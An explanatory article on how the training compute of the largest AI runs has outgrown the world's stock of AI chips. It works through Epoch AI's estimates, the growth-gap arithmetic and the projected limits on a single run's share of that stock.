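# Why AI training runs cannot keep growing faster than the world's stock of AI chips

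## What are training compute, the compute stock and a run's share of it?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers train large models on AI chips, which are processors that specialise in doying many simple calculations at once. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of these chips for weeks or months. Since 2020, the training compute of the largest runs has grown faster than the combined computing power of all the world's AI chips. The largest runs therefore use a rising share of that computing power, and the share cannot exceed 100%. Working out how long this can continue requires a few quantities with easily confused names.

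### Work and speed

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. It is the unit of computing work, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is the unit of computing speed. Some writers use "FLOPs" for work and "FLOPS" for speed, but "FLOP/s" is safer because those two terms differ only in the capitalization of one letter. The work a chip does is its speed multiplied by the time it runs. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, applies this to the NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. At a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, one H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour.

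Training compute is the total amount of computation, measured in FLOP, in the final training run of one model. It covers everything from pre-training (the long first phase, when a language model learns to predict text) through post-training (the later phases, when the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour). It excludes earlier experiments, abandoned runs, and the computation used to run the finished model for its users.

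Many developers do not publish their models' training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Estimation*, a documentation page from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, sets out two main methods. One is to count operations. A language model is trained on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting the numbers that make up the model, called parameters. For each token, a typical model needs about two FLOP per parameter to process the token and about four more to compute the corrections to the parameters. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens.

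The other method works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that peak that the chips reached. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, the developer reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 30% of their peak and estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The 2,500 days already combine the number of chips with the length of the run, so 100 chips for 25 days would give the same result as 250 chips for 10 days.

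A run's utilisation is the fraction of its chips' peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they must wait for data from memory or other chips, and because engineers cannot divide every calculation evenly among thousands of processors. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30–50%. The examples in its *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* range from 25% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows enough about a model, because that method doesn't require guessing the utilisation.

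### The stock and the additions to it

The compute stock is the combined peak speed of all the AI chips in existence at a given time. Additions are the computing power of the chips that manufacturers sell, or that owners install, during a period such as a quarter or a year. The two can grow at quite different rates. Suppose the stock is 10 units, 6 of which were added in the past year. If another 6 are added next year, the stock grows by 60% while additions do not grow at all. A growth rate for "AI compute" is therefore ambiguous unless we know whether it refers to the stock or to additions.

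Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips by summing its estimates of how many were added each quarter, since nobody counts the chips directly. For NVIDIA, the largest seller, Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing the company's AI chip revenue among its chip models, then dividing each model's revenue by an estimated price per chip. The results can be checked against figures from NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and the equivalent of 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch AI's estimates were 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.54 million for Blackwell. The method is evidently good enough for estimating the total stock, but less so for finer breakdowns of it.

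Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its total. It estimates that chips typically last 3–6 years, and sales have risen so quickly that chips old enough to have been retired make up only a small part of the total.

The delay between sale and use makes more difference. After NVIDIA sells a chip, it may still have to be installed in a server, and the server in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the computing power of the chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100s. The equivalent of about 16 million were running at that date if chips take one quarter to come into operation, or about 12 million if they take two. A training run on 100,000 H100s would use 0.5% of the 20 million or 0.83% of the 12 million.

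### H100-equivalents and number formats

Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. Instead, they are usually expressed as multiples of one familiar model. An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one H100. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of estimated shipments, calculates the multiple by dividing a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

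The "8-bit" matters because a chip has a different peak speed for each number format. The format sets how many bits (zeros and ones) the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. According to NVIDIA (2022), switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, from 989 trillion to 1,979 trillion operations per second.

Specification sheets can also overstate the speed available for training. NVIDIA's H100 product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit. These speeds assume sparsity, a feature that saves work on networks in which many parameters are zero in a regular pattern. The relevant speeds for training are those for ordinary ("dense") arithmetic, which are half as high, according to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet. The number 1,979 can therefore mean sparse 16-bit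 speed or dense 8-bit speed, and a reader who confuses them will be off by a factor of two.

A chip's value in H100e is usually the same whether it is calculated from 16-bit or 8-bit speed. The A100, NVIDIA's flagship before the H100, has a dense peak of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit and 624 trillion in 8-bit, which is about 0.32 H100e either way. The exceptions are chips with no 8-bit mode, for which Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says to use the 16-bit speed instead. Under this rule, a chip that matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but had no 8-bit mode would count as half an H100e, and as a whole one in a 16-bit count.

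The number format no longer cancels when H100e are converted back into FLOP/s. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute count every operation equally, whatever its precision. Dividing the FLOP of a 16-bit run by the 8-bit capacity of the world's chips therefore gives half the true share, unless utilisation is also measured against the 8-bit peak. Using one format throughout avoids this error.

H100e measures only theoretical peak speed. Two chips with the same peak can perform differently if one has faster memory or better connections to other chips, and this matters especially for inference, the running of finished models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists, among other reports, an index that compares inference hardware on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s. Epoch AI still considers operations per second the single most useful measure for adding up the world's chips.

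### The four factors of a training run

The hardware method of estimating training compute multiplies the run's chips, their peak speed, utilisation and time. The first two together make up the run's total peak speed, which one can also write as a fraction of the world's. That fraction is the hardware share: the part of the compute stock that one run occupies while it lasts. This gives an identity, true by definition for every run:

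**training compute = hardware share × compute stock × utilisation × duration**

The stock here is in FLOP/s and the duration in seconds, so the product is in FLOP.

A second share takes account of time. The annual share is a run's training compute divided by the work that the whole stock could do in one year at the same utilisation. Dividing the identity by that yearly capacity removes both the stock and the utilisation:

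annual share = (hardware share × stock × utilisation × duration) ÷ (stock × utilisation × one year) = hardware share × duration in years

In a hypothetical training run, a developer uses 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 35% utilisation, in 16-bit arithmetic, while the world's stock is 10 million H100e.

- The run's peak speed is 100,000 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
- At 35% utilisation the chips actually deliver 3.46 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.
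- Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the training compute is about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.
- The hardware share is 100,000 ÷ 10 million = 1%.
- The annual share is 1% × 90/365, or about 0.25%.

Ten million H100s at 35% utilisation would perform about 1.09 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. The run's 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 0.25% of that, the same annual share as before. By the operation-counting method, a model with one trillion parameters, all active on every token, would also need 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train on 45 trillion tokens.

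Two runs can have the same annual share but need different numbers of chips at once. A run that occupied 3% of the stock for 30 days would use as many chip-days as this one, and so have the same annual share, but the developer would have to assemble three times as many chips. The annual share is smaller than the share of the stock occupied for any run shorter than a year, and the two are equal for a run of exactly one year.

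### How a run can grow

Because the four factors multiply, so do their growth factors. If one run follows another, then

**growth in training compute = growth in hardware share × growth in stock × growth in utilisation × growth in duration**

Suppose the hypothetical developer trains a successor model after the world's stock has doubled. The new run uses the equivalent of 300,000 H100s for 120 days, again at 35% utilisation.

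| | First run | Successor | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 10 million H100e | 20 million H100e | 2 |
| Hardware share | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| Utilisation | 35% | 35% | 1 |
| Duration | 90 days | 120 days | 1.33 |
| **Training compute** | 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 4 |
| **Annual share** | 0.25% | 0.49% | 2 |

Training compute quadrupled while the stock only doubled. The remaining factor of two came from the larger hardware share and the longer run, which together doubled the annual share. At constant utilisation, whenever training compute grows faster than the stock, the annual share rises by the ratio of the two growth factors.

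Epoch AI applied a similar decomposition to real models. Its analysts fitted separate exponential trends to chip speed, the number of chips and training time. Speed times number is the run's total peak speed, so those two trends together correspond to hardware share times stock. The analysts calculated each trend's contribution using logarithms, which turn a product into a sum. By this method, the doubling of the stock in the invented case accounts for half of the growth, the larger hardware share for 29% and the longer run for 21%. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main breakdown because it had estimates for only 22 models and they showed only a slight upward trend.

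Switching to a smaller number format counts as a gain in utilisation, not a fifth way to grow, if utilisation is always measured against the chips' 8-bit peak. That peak is twice the 16-bit peak, so the first developer's run, which reached 35% of the 16-bit peak, had a utilisation of only 17.5%. If the developer had trained in 8-bit arithmetic and reached 35% of the 8-bit peak, the same chips would have performed 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 90 days, and neither share would have changed. Developers can repeat this step only a few times. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) traces the common formats from 32 bits down to 8 or 4 and finds little or no room to go lower.

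### What the other chips do

In the invented world, 99% of the stock is used for something other than the run. Part of it supports the same effort, since developers need chips to run experiments and serve finished models. Much of the rest has no connection with the most advanced language models. Google and Meta run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see, and many of these are now large neural networks. Cloud companies rent chips to outside customers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which own few of the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that chips are also used by smaller developers, by companies that run freely downloadable models, and for image, sound, biology and robotics models. The largest owners divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and their other products, and Epoch AI has not been able to determine which use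 is the biggest.

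## How fast have the largest training runs and the chip stock each grown?

Since 2020, the training compute of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about five each year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown by a factor of two to three. Nearly all the public estimates of these rates come from Epoch AI, which has published several of each. Its training estimates agree closely, but its chip estimates vary much more, mostly because they measure different things over different periods.

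### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI plots each model's training compute against its publication date on a logarithmic scale. Equal steps up the scale multiply compute by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the best-fitting line gives the yearly growth factor.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* fits a trend to 42 language models released in 2020 or later, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. The fitted growth rate is 4.8× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.1× to 5.6×. That interval should contain the true rate nine times out of ten if the method's assumptions hold. The difference between the two ends compounds. Over five years, growth at 4.1× a year multiplies training compute by about 1,200, and growth at 5.6× multiplies it by about 5,500.

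Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of headline statistics updated in November 2026, gives a more recent and slightly higher figure of 5× a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for this rate. The trend among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold, which at 5× a year takes 5.7 years, or from the start of 2020 to roughly the autumn of 2025.

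Growth is similar across a wider group of notable models, not just the very largest. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports that their training compute grew 4.1× a year between 2010 and May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7× to 4.6×. An earlier analysis, from 2022, found about 4×, so the rate hardly changed after Epoch AI tripled its number of compute estimates.

Growth is much harder to measure over short periods. When the same analysts fitted only the models released after February 2022, they had two years of data and got 4.4× a year, with an interval from 1.5× to 11.8×. A slowdown that began in 2025 or 2026 might therefore take years to show up in a fit of this kind.

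### Estimates for closed models

Most of the largest models are closed, meaning their developers don't release them for download. Developers also rarely publish these models' parameter or token counts, so outsiders have to use the hardware method instead and guess whatever the developer has not disclosed. Sometimes a developer says how a new model's training compute compares with an old one's, for example that it took ten times as much.

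A single estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of three. Suppose an outsider knows which chips a developer used, but not whether the run lasted 60 days or 120, or whether the chips reached 30% of their peak speed or 50%. A 120-day run at 50% would use 3.3 times as much training compute as a 60-day run at 30%.

Such errors affect the growth rate less. Random errors partly cancel across the 42 models. A steady drift would matter more, but its effect would still be limited. If outsiders had estimated the 2020 models correctly but gradually come to overestimate new ones, by a factor of two after five years, the true growth rate would be 4.2× a year instead of 4.8×.

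The larger problem is that estimates for the leading models become scarce after early 2025. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and Epoch AI still named its run as the largest in a summary that also lists polling data from July 2026, so Epoch apparently had no larger estimate for any flagship model released in between. If the largest run had kept growing 5× a year from Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, but nobody outside the companies can say whether one did. Newer models also don't always take more compute to train. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

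The 5× rate therefore describes 2020 to 2025 well. Applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation, even though Epoch AI still publishes it as the growth rate "since 2020".

### NVIDIA's chips since 2019

Epoch AI's longest series for chips covers NVIDIA alone and ends in 2024. Like the sales database, it starts from NVIDIA's data centre revenue, but Epoch AI followed a different procedure:

1. The analysts treated 80% of the revenue as spending on AI chips and the rest as spending on networking equipment.
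2. They divided the chip spending among NVIDIA's models in the proportions found in Epoch AI's database of known computing clusters, which covers only about a fifth of the total.
3. They converted spending into numbers of chips, assuming that the price of each model falls 30% a year.
4. They multiplied the number of chips by each model's peak speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic.
5. They allowed three months between a chip's sale and its first use, and subtracted failed chips on the assumption that chips last five years on average.

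An exponential trend fitted to the running total of chip computing power gives growth of 2.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.2× to 2.5×. The total at the end of 2024 was about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to the combined 16-bit speed of 3.9 million H100s.

The interval accounts only for uncertainty about which clusters happen to be in the database. The analysts tested their other assumptions separately. Assuming an average chip lifetime of three or nine years left the rate at 2.3×. Assuming different price declines, or delays of one to six months before first use, gave 2.3× to 2.4×. Grouping the data by year instead of by quarter lowered the rate to 2.1×. These changes are small, so 2.3× is a robust average for these chips and years.

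It describes individual years less well. By Epoch AI's totals, the stock of NVIDIA chips grew 2.6× during 2022, 1.7× during 2023 and 2.7× during 2024.

### Chips from all the major designers

In January 2026, Epoch AI published a broader estimate that also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimated growth of 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Epoch AI fitted this trend to the computing power sold in each quarter, so 3.3× is the growth rate of additions to the stock, although Epoch AI describes it as growth in "total available computing capacity".

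The starting date pushes this rate up, because the period includes the rush to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. The sales figures behind the estimate total about 91,000 H100e for the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 for the last quarter of 2023, an increase of nearly 6× in one year.

Gaps in the early data also raise the estimated growth rate. The figures for 2022 and 2023 cover only NVIDIA and Google, and those for other designers start in 2024. Epoch AI considers the effect minimal, saying that these other designers made less than 10% of all chips in early 2024. But in its table they account for about 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year. Additions to the stock grew 4.1× between 2023 and 2024 with the other designers included, and 3.1× for NVIDIA and Google alone.

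Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the total stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. This is consistent with the sales figures, which add up to about 7 million H100e by the end of 2024. Epoch AI puts the total a year later at about 20 million, which implies that manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower total of more than 15 million in January 2026, but Epoch AI then had NVIDIA's revenue only up to October 2025.

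The newest estimate covers additions to the chip stock. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, after growing roughly 6× in 2023. At 2.5× a year, quarterly additions double every nine months.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between two generations of chips. NVIDIA had recently begun shipping its new Rubin chips but had recorded no revenue from them in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

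Sales of Google's chips have grown at a similar pace. Broadcom, which supplies most of them, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about 2.5 times the 0.8 million or so H100e of Google chips in the January sales figures for the same quarter of 2025.

### Why the estimates differ

| Growth per year | 90% interval | What grew | Whose chips | Period |
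|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | 2.2–2.5× | Stock | NVIDIA | 2019–2024 |
| About 6× | – | Additions | All major designers | 2023 |
| 3.3× | 2.7–4.1× | Additions | All major designers | 2022–2025 |
| About 3× | – | Stock | All major designers | 2025 |
| About 2.5× | – | Additions | All major designers | 2024–2026 |

The sources behind these figures largely agree on the number of chips. The cluster-based series puts the stock of NVIDIA chips at about 3.9 million H100e at the end of 2024, and the newer sales data give the same total. NVIDIA sold about 3.5 million H100e from early 2022 to September 2024, the last month whose chips could have been running by December, and about 0.4 million were already in use at the start of 2022.

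Most of the variation comes from the period each average covers. The 2023 boom has a lot of weight in an average from 2022 to 2025, less in one that starts in 2019, and none in one that starts in 2024.

The stock of AI chips has grown at a similar rate whether the estimate covers NVIDIA alone or every designer. Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's share of the total at over 60%, so about 12 million of the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 were NVIDIA's. NVIDIA's stock was about 67,000 H100e at the start of 2020, so it grew 2.4× a year over the six years. If NVIDIA had made every AI chip in 2020, the total stock would have grown 2.6× a year. Google already had its own chips by then, so the true rate for all designers is between 2.4× and 2.6×. The 2020 figure is rough, but doubling or halving it changes the yearly rate by only about 12%.

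The number format matters even less. Epoch AI measured the NVIDIA series in 16-bit speed and the sales data in 8-bit speed, but this affects the H100e value of only a few chips. One is Google's TPU v4, which counts as 0.14 H100e in the sales data but would count as 0.28 at 16-bit speed. Halving the value of older chips makes later growth look faster, but the TPU v4 made up only 14% of additions in early 2023 and soon dropped out of the figures.

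Measuring capacity differently can change the growth rate much more. In November 2026, Jason Li of Epoch AI reported that 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6× in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had grown 4.6×. Training compute is a count of operations, so its growth should be compared with the 2.6× figure.

### From additions to the stock

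The estimate of 2.5× a year since 2024 is for growth in additions to the chip stock. If additions keep growing at that rate, the stock will eventually grow 2.5× a year too.

Call the stock *S*, the past year's additions *A*, and the yearly growth factor of additions *g*. The next year's additions are *g* × *A*, so the stock rises to *S* + *gA*. Dividing by *S* gives

**growth of the stock = 1 + g × (A ÷ S)**

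where *A* ÷ *S* is the fraction of the stock that is less than a year old. At the end of 2025 this was 13 million out of 20 million, or 65%. With additions growing 2.5×, the stock would grow by a factor of 1 + 2.5 × 0.65, or about 2.6, in 2026. Continuing the calculation gives the following, in millions of H100e:

| End of year | Added during the year | Stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
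| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 2.9× |
| 2026 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 2.63× |
| 2027 | 81 | 134 | 2.55× |
| 2028 | 203 | 337 | 2.52× |

The table assumes that chipmakers can sustain 2.5×, which is far from certain. Its purpose is to show how quickly the two rates converge.

The two growth rates converge because older chips soon become a small share of the stock. After additions have grown 2.5× a year for a long time, the stock consists of this year's additions, last year's, which were 2.5 times smaller, those of the year before, which were 6.25 times smaller, and so on, for a total of 1.67 times this year's additions. Because that multiple is fixed, the stock grows at the same rate as additions, and 60% of it is less than a year old. At the end of 2025 the share was 65%, a little higher because of the earlier boom, so the stock will grow slightly faster than additions for a few years.

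For the same reason, it makes little difference whether an estimate covers all the chips sold or only those in operation. If every chip stopped working after five years, the stock would be about 1% smaller, because additions five years ago were about 1/98 of today's. A constant delay between sale and use would make the working stock smaller without changing its long-run growth rate. While the delay was lengthening, however, the working stock would grow more slowly than the total sold.

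### The growth gap

The growth gap is the yearly growth factor of frontier training compute divided by that of the compute stock. If the gap is 2 and utilisation stays constant, the annual share of the largest run doubles every year. The estimates above can be paired in several ways:

| Training compute | Chips | Growth gap | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8×, since 2020 | 2.3×, NVIDIA's stock, 2019–2024 | 2.1 | Yes, for NVIDIA's chips |
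| 5×, since 2020 | 2.4–2.6×, stock of all designers, 2020–2025 | 1.9–2.1 | Yes, though the starting stock is rough |
| 5×, since 2020 | 2.5×, additions, 2024–2026 | 2.0 | Only as a projection |
| 5×, since 2020 | About 3×, stock of all designers, 2025 | 1.7 | No: a long average against one year |
| 5×, since 2020 | 3.3×, additions, 2022–2025 | 1.5 | No: additions, and a later start |
| 4×, the low end of the interval | About 3×, stock of all designers, 2025 | 1.3 | No: a deliberately low case |

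The top two pairs compare a chip stock with training compute over nearly the same years, and both give a gap of about 2. For the first pair, combining the two 90% intervals as if their errors were independent gives a range of 1.8 to 2.5. On this evidence, the gap was almost certainly well above 1 from 2020 to 2025.

Some of that gap may have come from better utilisation instead of a rising share of the world's chips. For example, if all frontier developers had moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic over five years, the doubling in speed would explain growth of 1.15× a year. With a gap of 2.1× a year, the share would then have grown 1.8× a year.

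The pair that uses 2.5× for additions is the most useful for looking ahead, since the stock should soon be growing at about that rate. Its training figure is weaker, because it comes almost entirely from models released before 2026. The low values at the bottom of the table therefore remain possible. The stock tripled in 2025, and if training compute grew only 4× that year, the gap was 1.3. There are too few estimates for models from 2025 and 2026 to rule that out.

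## Why can the difference in growth rates not last?

At a growth gap of 2, the annual share doubles every year, so a share that starts at 0.1% would reach 51% after nine years and pass 100% in the tenth. One of the two growth rates has to change before then.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. A training run can use only chips that exist while it lasts.
2. Its hardware share has a ceiling below 100%.
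3. Its duration and utilisation also have upper limits.
4. The compute stock grows more slowly than training compute.

Once hardware share, utilisation and duration have reached their limits, the stock of chips is the only one of the four factors that can still grow, so training compute can grow no faster than the stock. Epoch AI similarly argues that the combined speed of the chips used for frontier runs can grow faster than the world total only by taking up a larger fraction of it, which "cannot go on indefinitely".

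Part of the reason is arithmetic. If training compute grows by a factor *a* each year and the stock of chips by a smaller factor *b*, their ratio grows by a factor of *a* ÷ *b* each year and eventually exceeds any fixed number, however small it was at the start. But a training run cannot use more than 100% of the stock, and a chip cannot run faster than its peak speed.

The rest of the argument is empirical. A training run could in principle use 100% of the world's AI chips, but the practical limit is lower because people want chips for other things, such as running finished models. Training time has no mathematical limit either, though developers have good reasons not to train one model for much longer than a year. Measurements from 2020 to 2025 show the stock of chips growing more slowly than training runs, but chipmakers could in principle expand it faster in later years.

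Raising utilisation could sustain the difference only briefly. A developer whose chips now run at 35% of peak speed could gain at most a factor of 2.9, which would cover a growth gap of a factor of 2 per year for a year and a half. Reaching 50%, the top of the typical range, would cover it for six months.

The two growth rates therefore have to converge, which could happen through slower growth in training compute or faster growth in chip production. This applies only to long-run averages, so the share could stand still for two years and then jump. Even if growth slowed to 2.5× a year, training compute would still increase about 100-fold in five years, compared with about 3,000-fold at 5×.

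### How long a given ceiling lasts

If the present annual share is *s* and the growth gap is *G*, the share after *t* years is *s* × *G*ᵗ. Setting this equal to a ceiling *c* and taking logarithms gives the time left:

**years left = ln(c ÷ s) ÷ ln(G)**

The ceiling here applies to the annual share, so it equals the largest possible hardware share multiplied by the longest possible training duration in years. The formula assumes that utilisation and the gap between the growth rates stay constant.

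Because the ceiling appears inside a logarithm, raising it buys surprisingly little time. Doubling it adds ln 2 ÷ ln *G* years, whatever the ceiling was before:

| Growth gap | Time gained by doubling the ceiling | Time gained by a ceiling ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 year | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.3 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |

If a training run's share of the world's computing power doubles each year (a gap of 2), doubling the estimate of the largest share one run could take adds one year to the time left. The size of the gap matters more, because the time left grows without limit as the gap approaches 1.

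The same formula applies to a company's total computing power. Epoch AI imagines two developers that together use 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows 1.33× a year, so it doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company's computing power will grow 3.4× a year until December 2027. This is the product of 2.25× annual growth in the global stock and 1.5× annual growth in the company's share. A share growing 1.5× a year doubles in 1.7 years.

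### The share from GPT-3 to Grok-3

Nobody publishes the present share, but the share can be calculated for a few past models. Epoch AI's table of installed NVIDIA chips gives their combined 16-bit speed for each quarter. In the second quarter of 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, the total was 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 35% utilisation, those chips could have performed 9.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year.

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022) gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. About 230 of NVIDIA's V100 chips could have done that in a year. NVIDIA's installed chips were equivalent to about 670,000 V100s at the time, so training GPT-3 took 0.034% of what they could have done in a year.

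OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, and xAI has not disclosed that of Grok-3, the predecessor of Grok 4. The usual outside estimates are about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The same calculation then gives:

| Model | Training compute | NVIDIA chips installed | Annual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (mid-2020) | 0.03% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s (third quarter of 2022) | 0.3% |
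| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s (end of 2024) | 1.1% |

The share rose about 30-fold in four and a half years, or 2.1× a year, which matches the growth gap for NVIDIA's chips over nearly the same period. The match is more a consistency check than independent confirmation, because the calculation uses the same table of chips and three of the period's largest models.

Each entry depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently. GPT-3 probably ran at about 25% utilisation, which would raise its share to 0.05%. The GPT-4 entry uses the stock from when OpenAI finished training the model, about seven months before its release. With the larger stock of early 2023, the share would be 0.2%. The table also counts only NVIDIA chips. Epoch AI notes that Google's TPU chips may provide about as much computing power as NVIDIA's, which would halve all three shares. None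 of these corrections comes close to cancelling a 30-fold rise.

### From Grok-3 to Grok 4

For more recent years, the stock can include chips from all the major designers. Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly sales add up to 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024 and 12.6 million by the middle of 2025. Based on these totals, Grok-3 had an annual share of about 0.6%. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest run with a public estimate, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which gives it a share of about 0.4%.

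Grok 4 used a smaller share of the world's AI chip stock than Grok-3 did, because it took only about 9% more training compute while the stock grew by 83% in half a year. If training compute had grown at the usual 5× a year, a model released five months after Grok-3 would have taken about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

If chips take three months to come into operation, both shares are higher, but the share still falls from about 0.8% for Grok-3 to 0.5% for Grok 4. The fall is more sensitive to errors in the training estimates. If the estimate for Grok-3 is 25% too high and the one for Grok 4 is 25% too low, the share hardly changed.

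Even if the estimates are right, two models from one developer are weak evidence about the trend. They came out five months apart, while the stock of chips was growing unusually fast, and other developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate. The pair does show that a developer's new flagship can use a smaller share of the world's computing power than its last one.

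This makes the growth gap of 2 a less certain guide to the years after early 2025. It does not contradict the argument, which is only that the share cannot rise forever. Each period in which the share stays flat or falls delays the limit.

### The outermost limit

An annual share of 100% would mean using every AI chip in the world for a full year to train one model. Realistic ceilings are much lower, but this one is worth calculating because it does not depend on a judgement about what companies or governments would tolerate.

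| Starting point | 100% at a gap of 2 | 100% at a gap of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3: 0.61% at the end of 2024 | 2032 | 2037 |
| Grok 4: 0.36% in mid-2025 | 2033 | 2039 |

For Grok 4 and a gap of 2, the calculation is ln(100 ÷ 0.36) ÷ ln 2, or 8.1 years from mid-2025. A threefold error in the starting share would move the date by 1.6 years. Lowering the gap to 1.5 would delay it by nearly six years.

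The physical limit is therefore years away, but it is nearer than it seems from today's tiny share. Grok 4's training run would have to grow almost 280-fold relative to the stock to reach the limit, which takes only about eight doublings at a gap of 2.

### OpenAI's trend of 2018

People have made versions of this argument since they first measured the growth of training compute. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the training compute of well-known AI systems from AlexNet, the image recogniser that started the deep learning boom in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Over that period, the compute used in the largest runs grew more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

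A doubling every 3.4 months means growth of more than 10× a year. Better chips accounted for part of this growth, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips eventually, and physics to limit their efficiency. But the chips for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars to buy, companies could move chips from inference to training, and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on all computer hardware. OpenAI concluded that the trend might continue for "several more years" and that absolute limits were far away.

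At 10× a year and constant prices, a $5 million purchase grows to $1 trillion in only 5.3 years. Falling prices would have extended this somewhat. If the number of chips in a training run grew 11.5× a year while the world's stock grew 2.3×, the run's share of the stock would grow 5× a year, and doubling the ceiling on that share would delay reaching it by only five months.

Two months later, Carey (2018) did such a calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, with money in place of chips. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments that preceded the final run. Allowing for cheaper computing, he expected the cost of the largest experiment to rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If the United States government spent 1% of GDP on one experiment, as it once did on the Manhattan Project, the trend would reach that $200 billion ceiling in five or six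 years. A large technology company could spend perhaps $20 billion, which would sustain the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Lowering the ceiling tenfold therefore ends the trend only about a year and a quarter sooner.

Specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper than expected would add three or four years, so Carey estimated that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might end earlier. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was more confident. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology.

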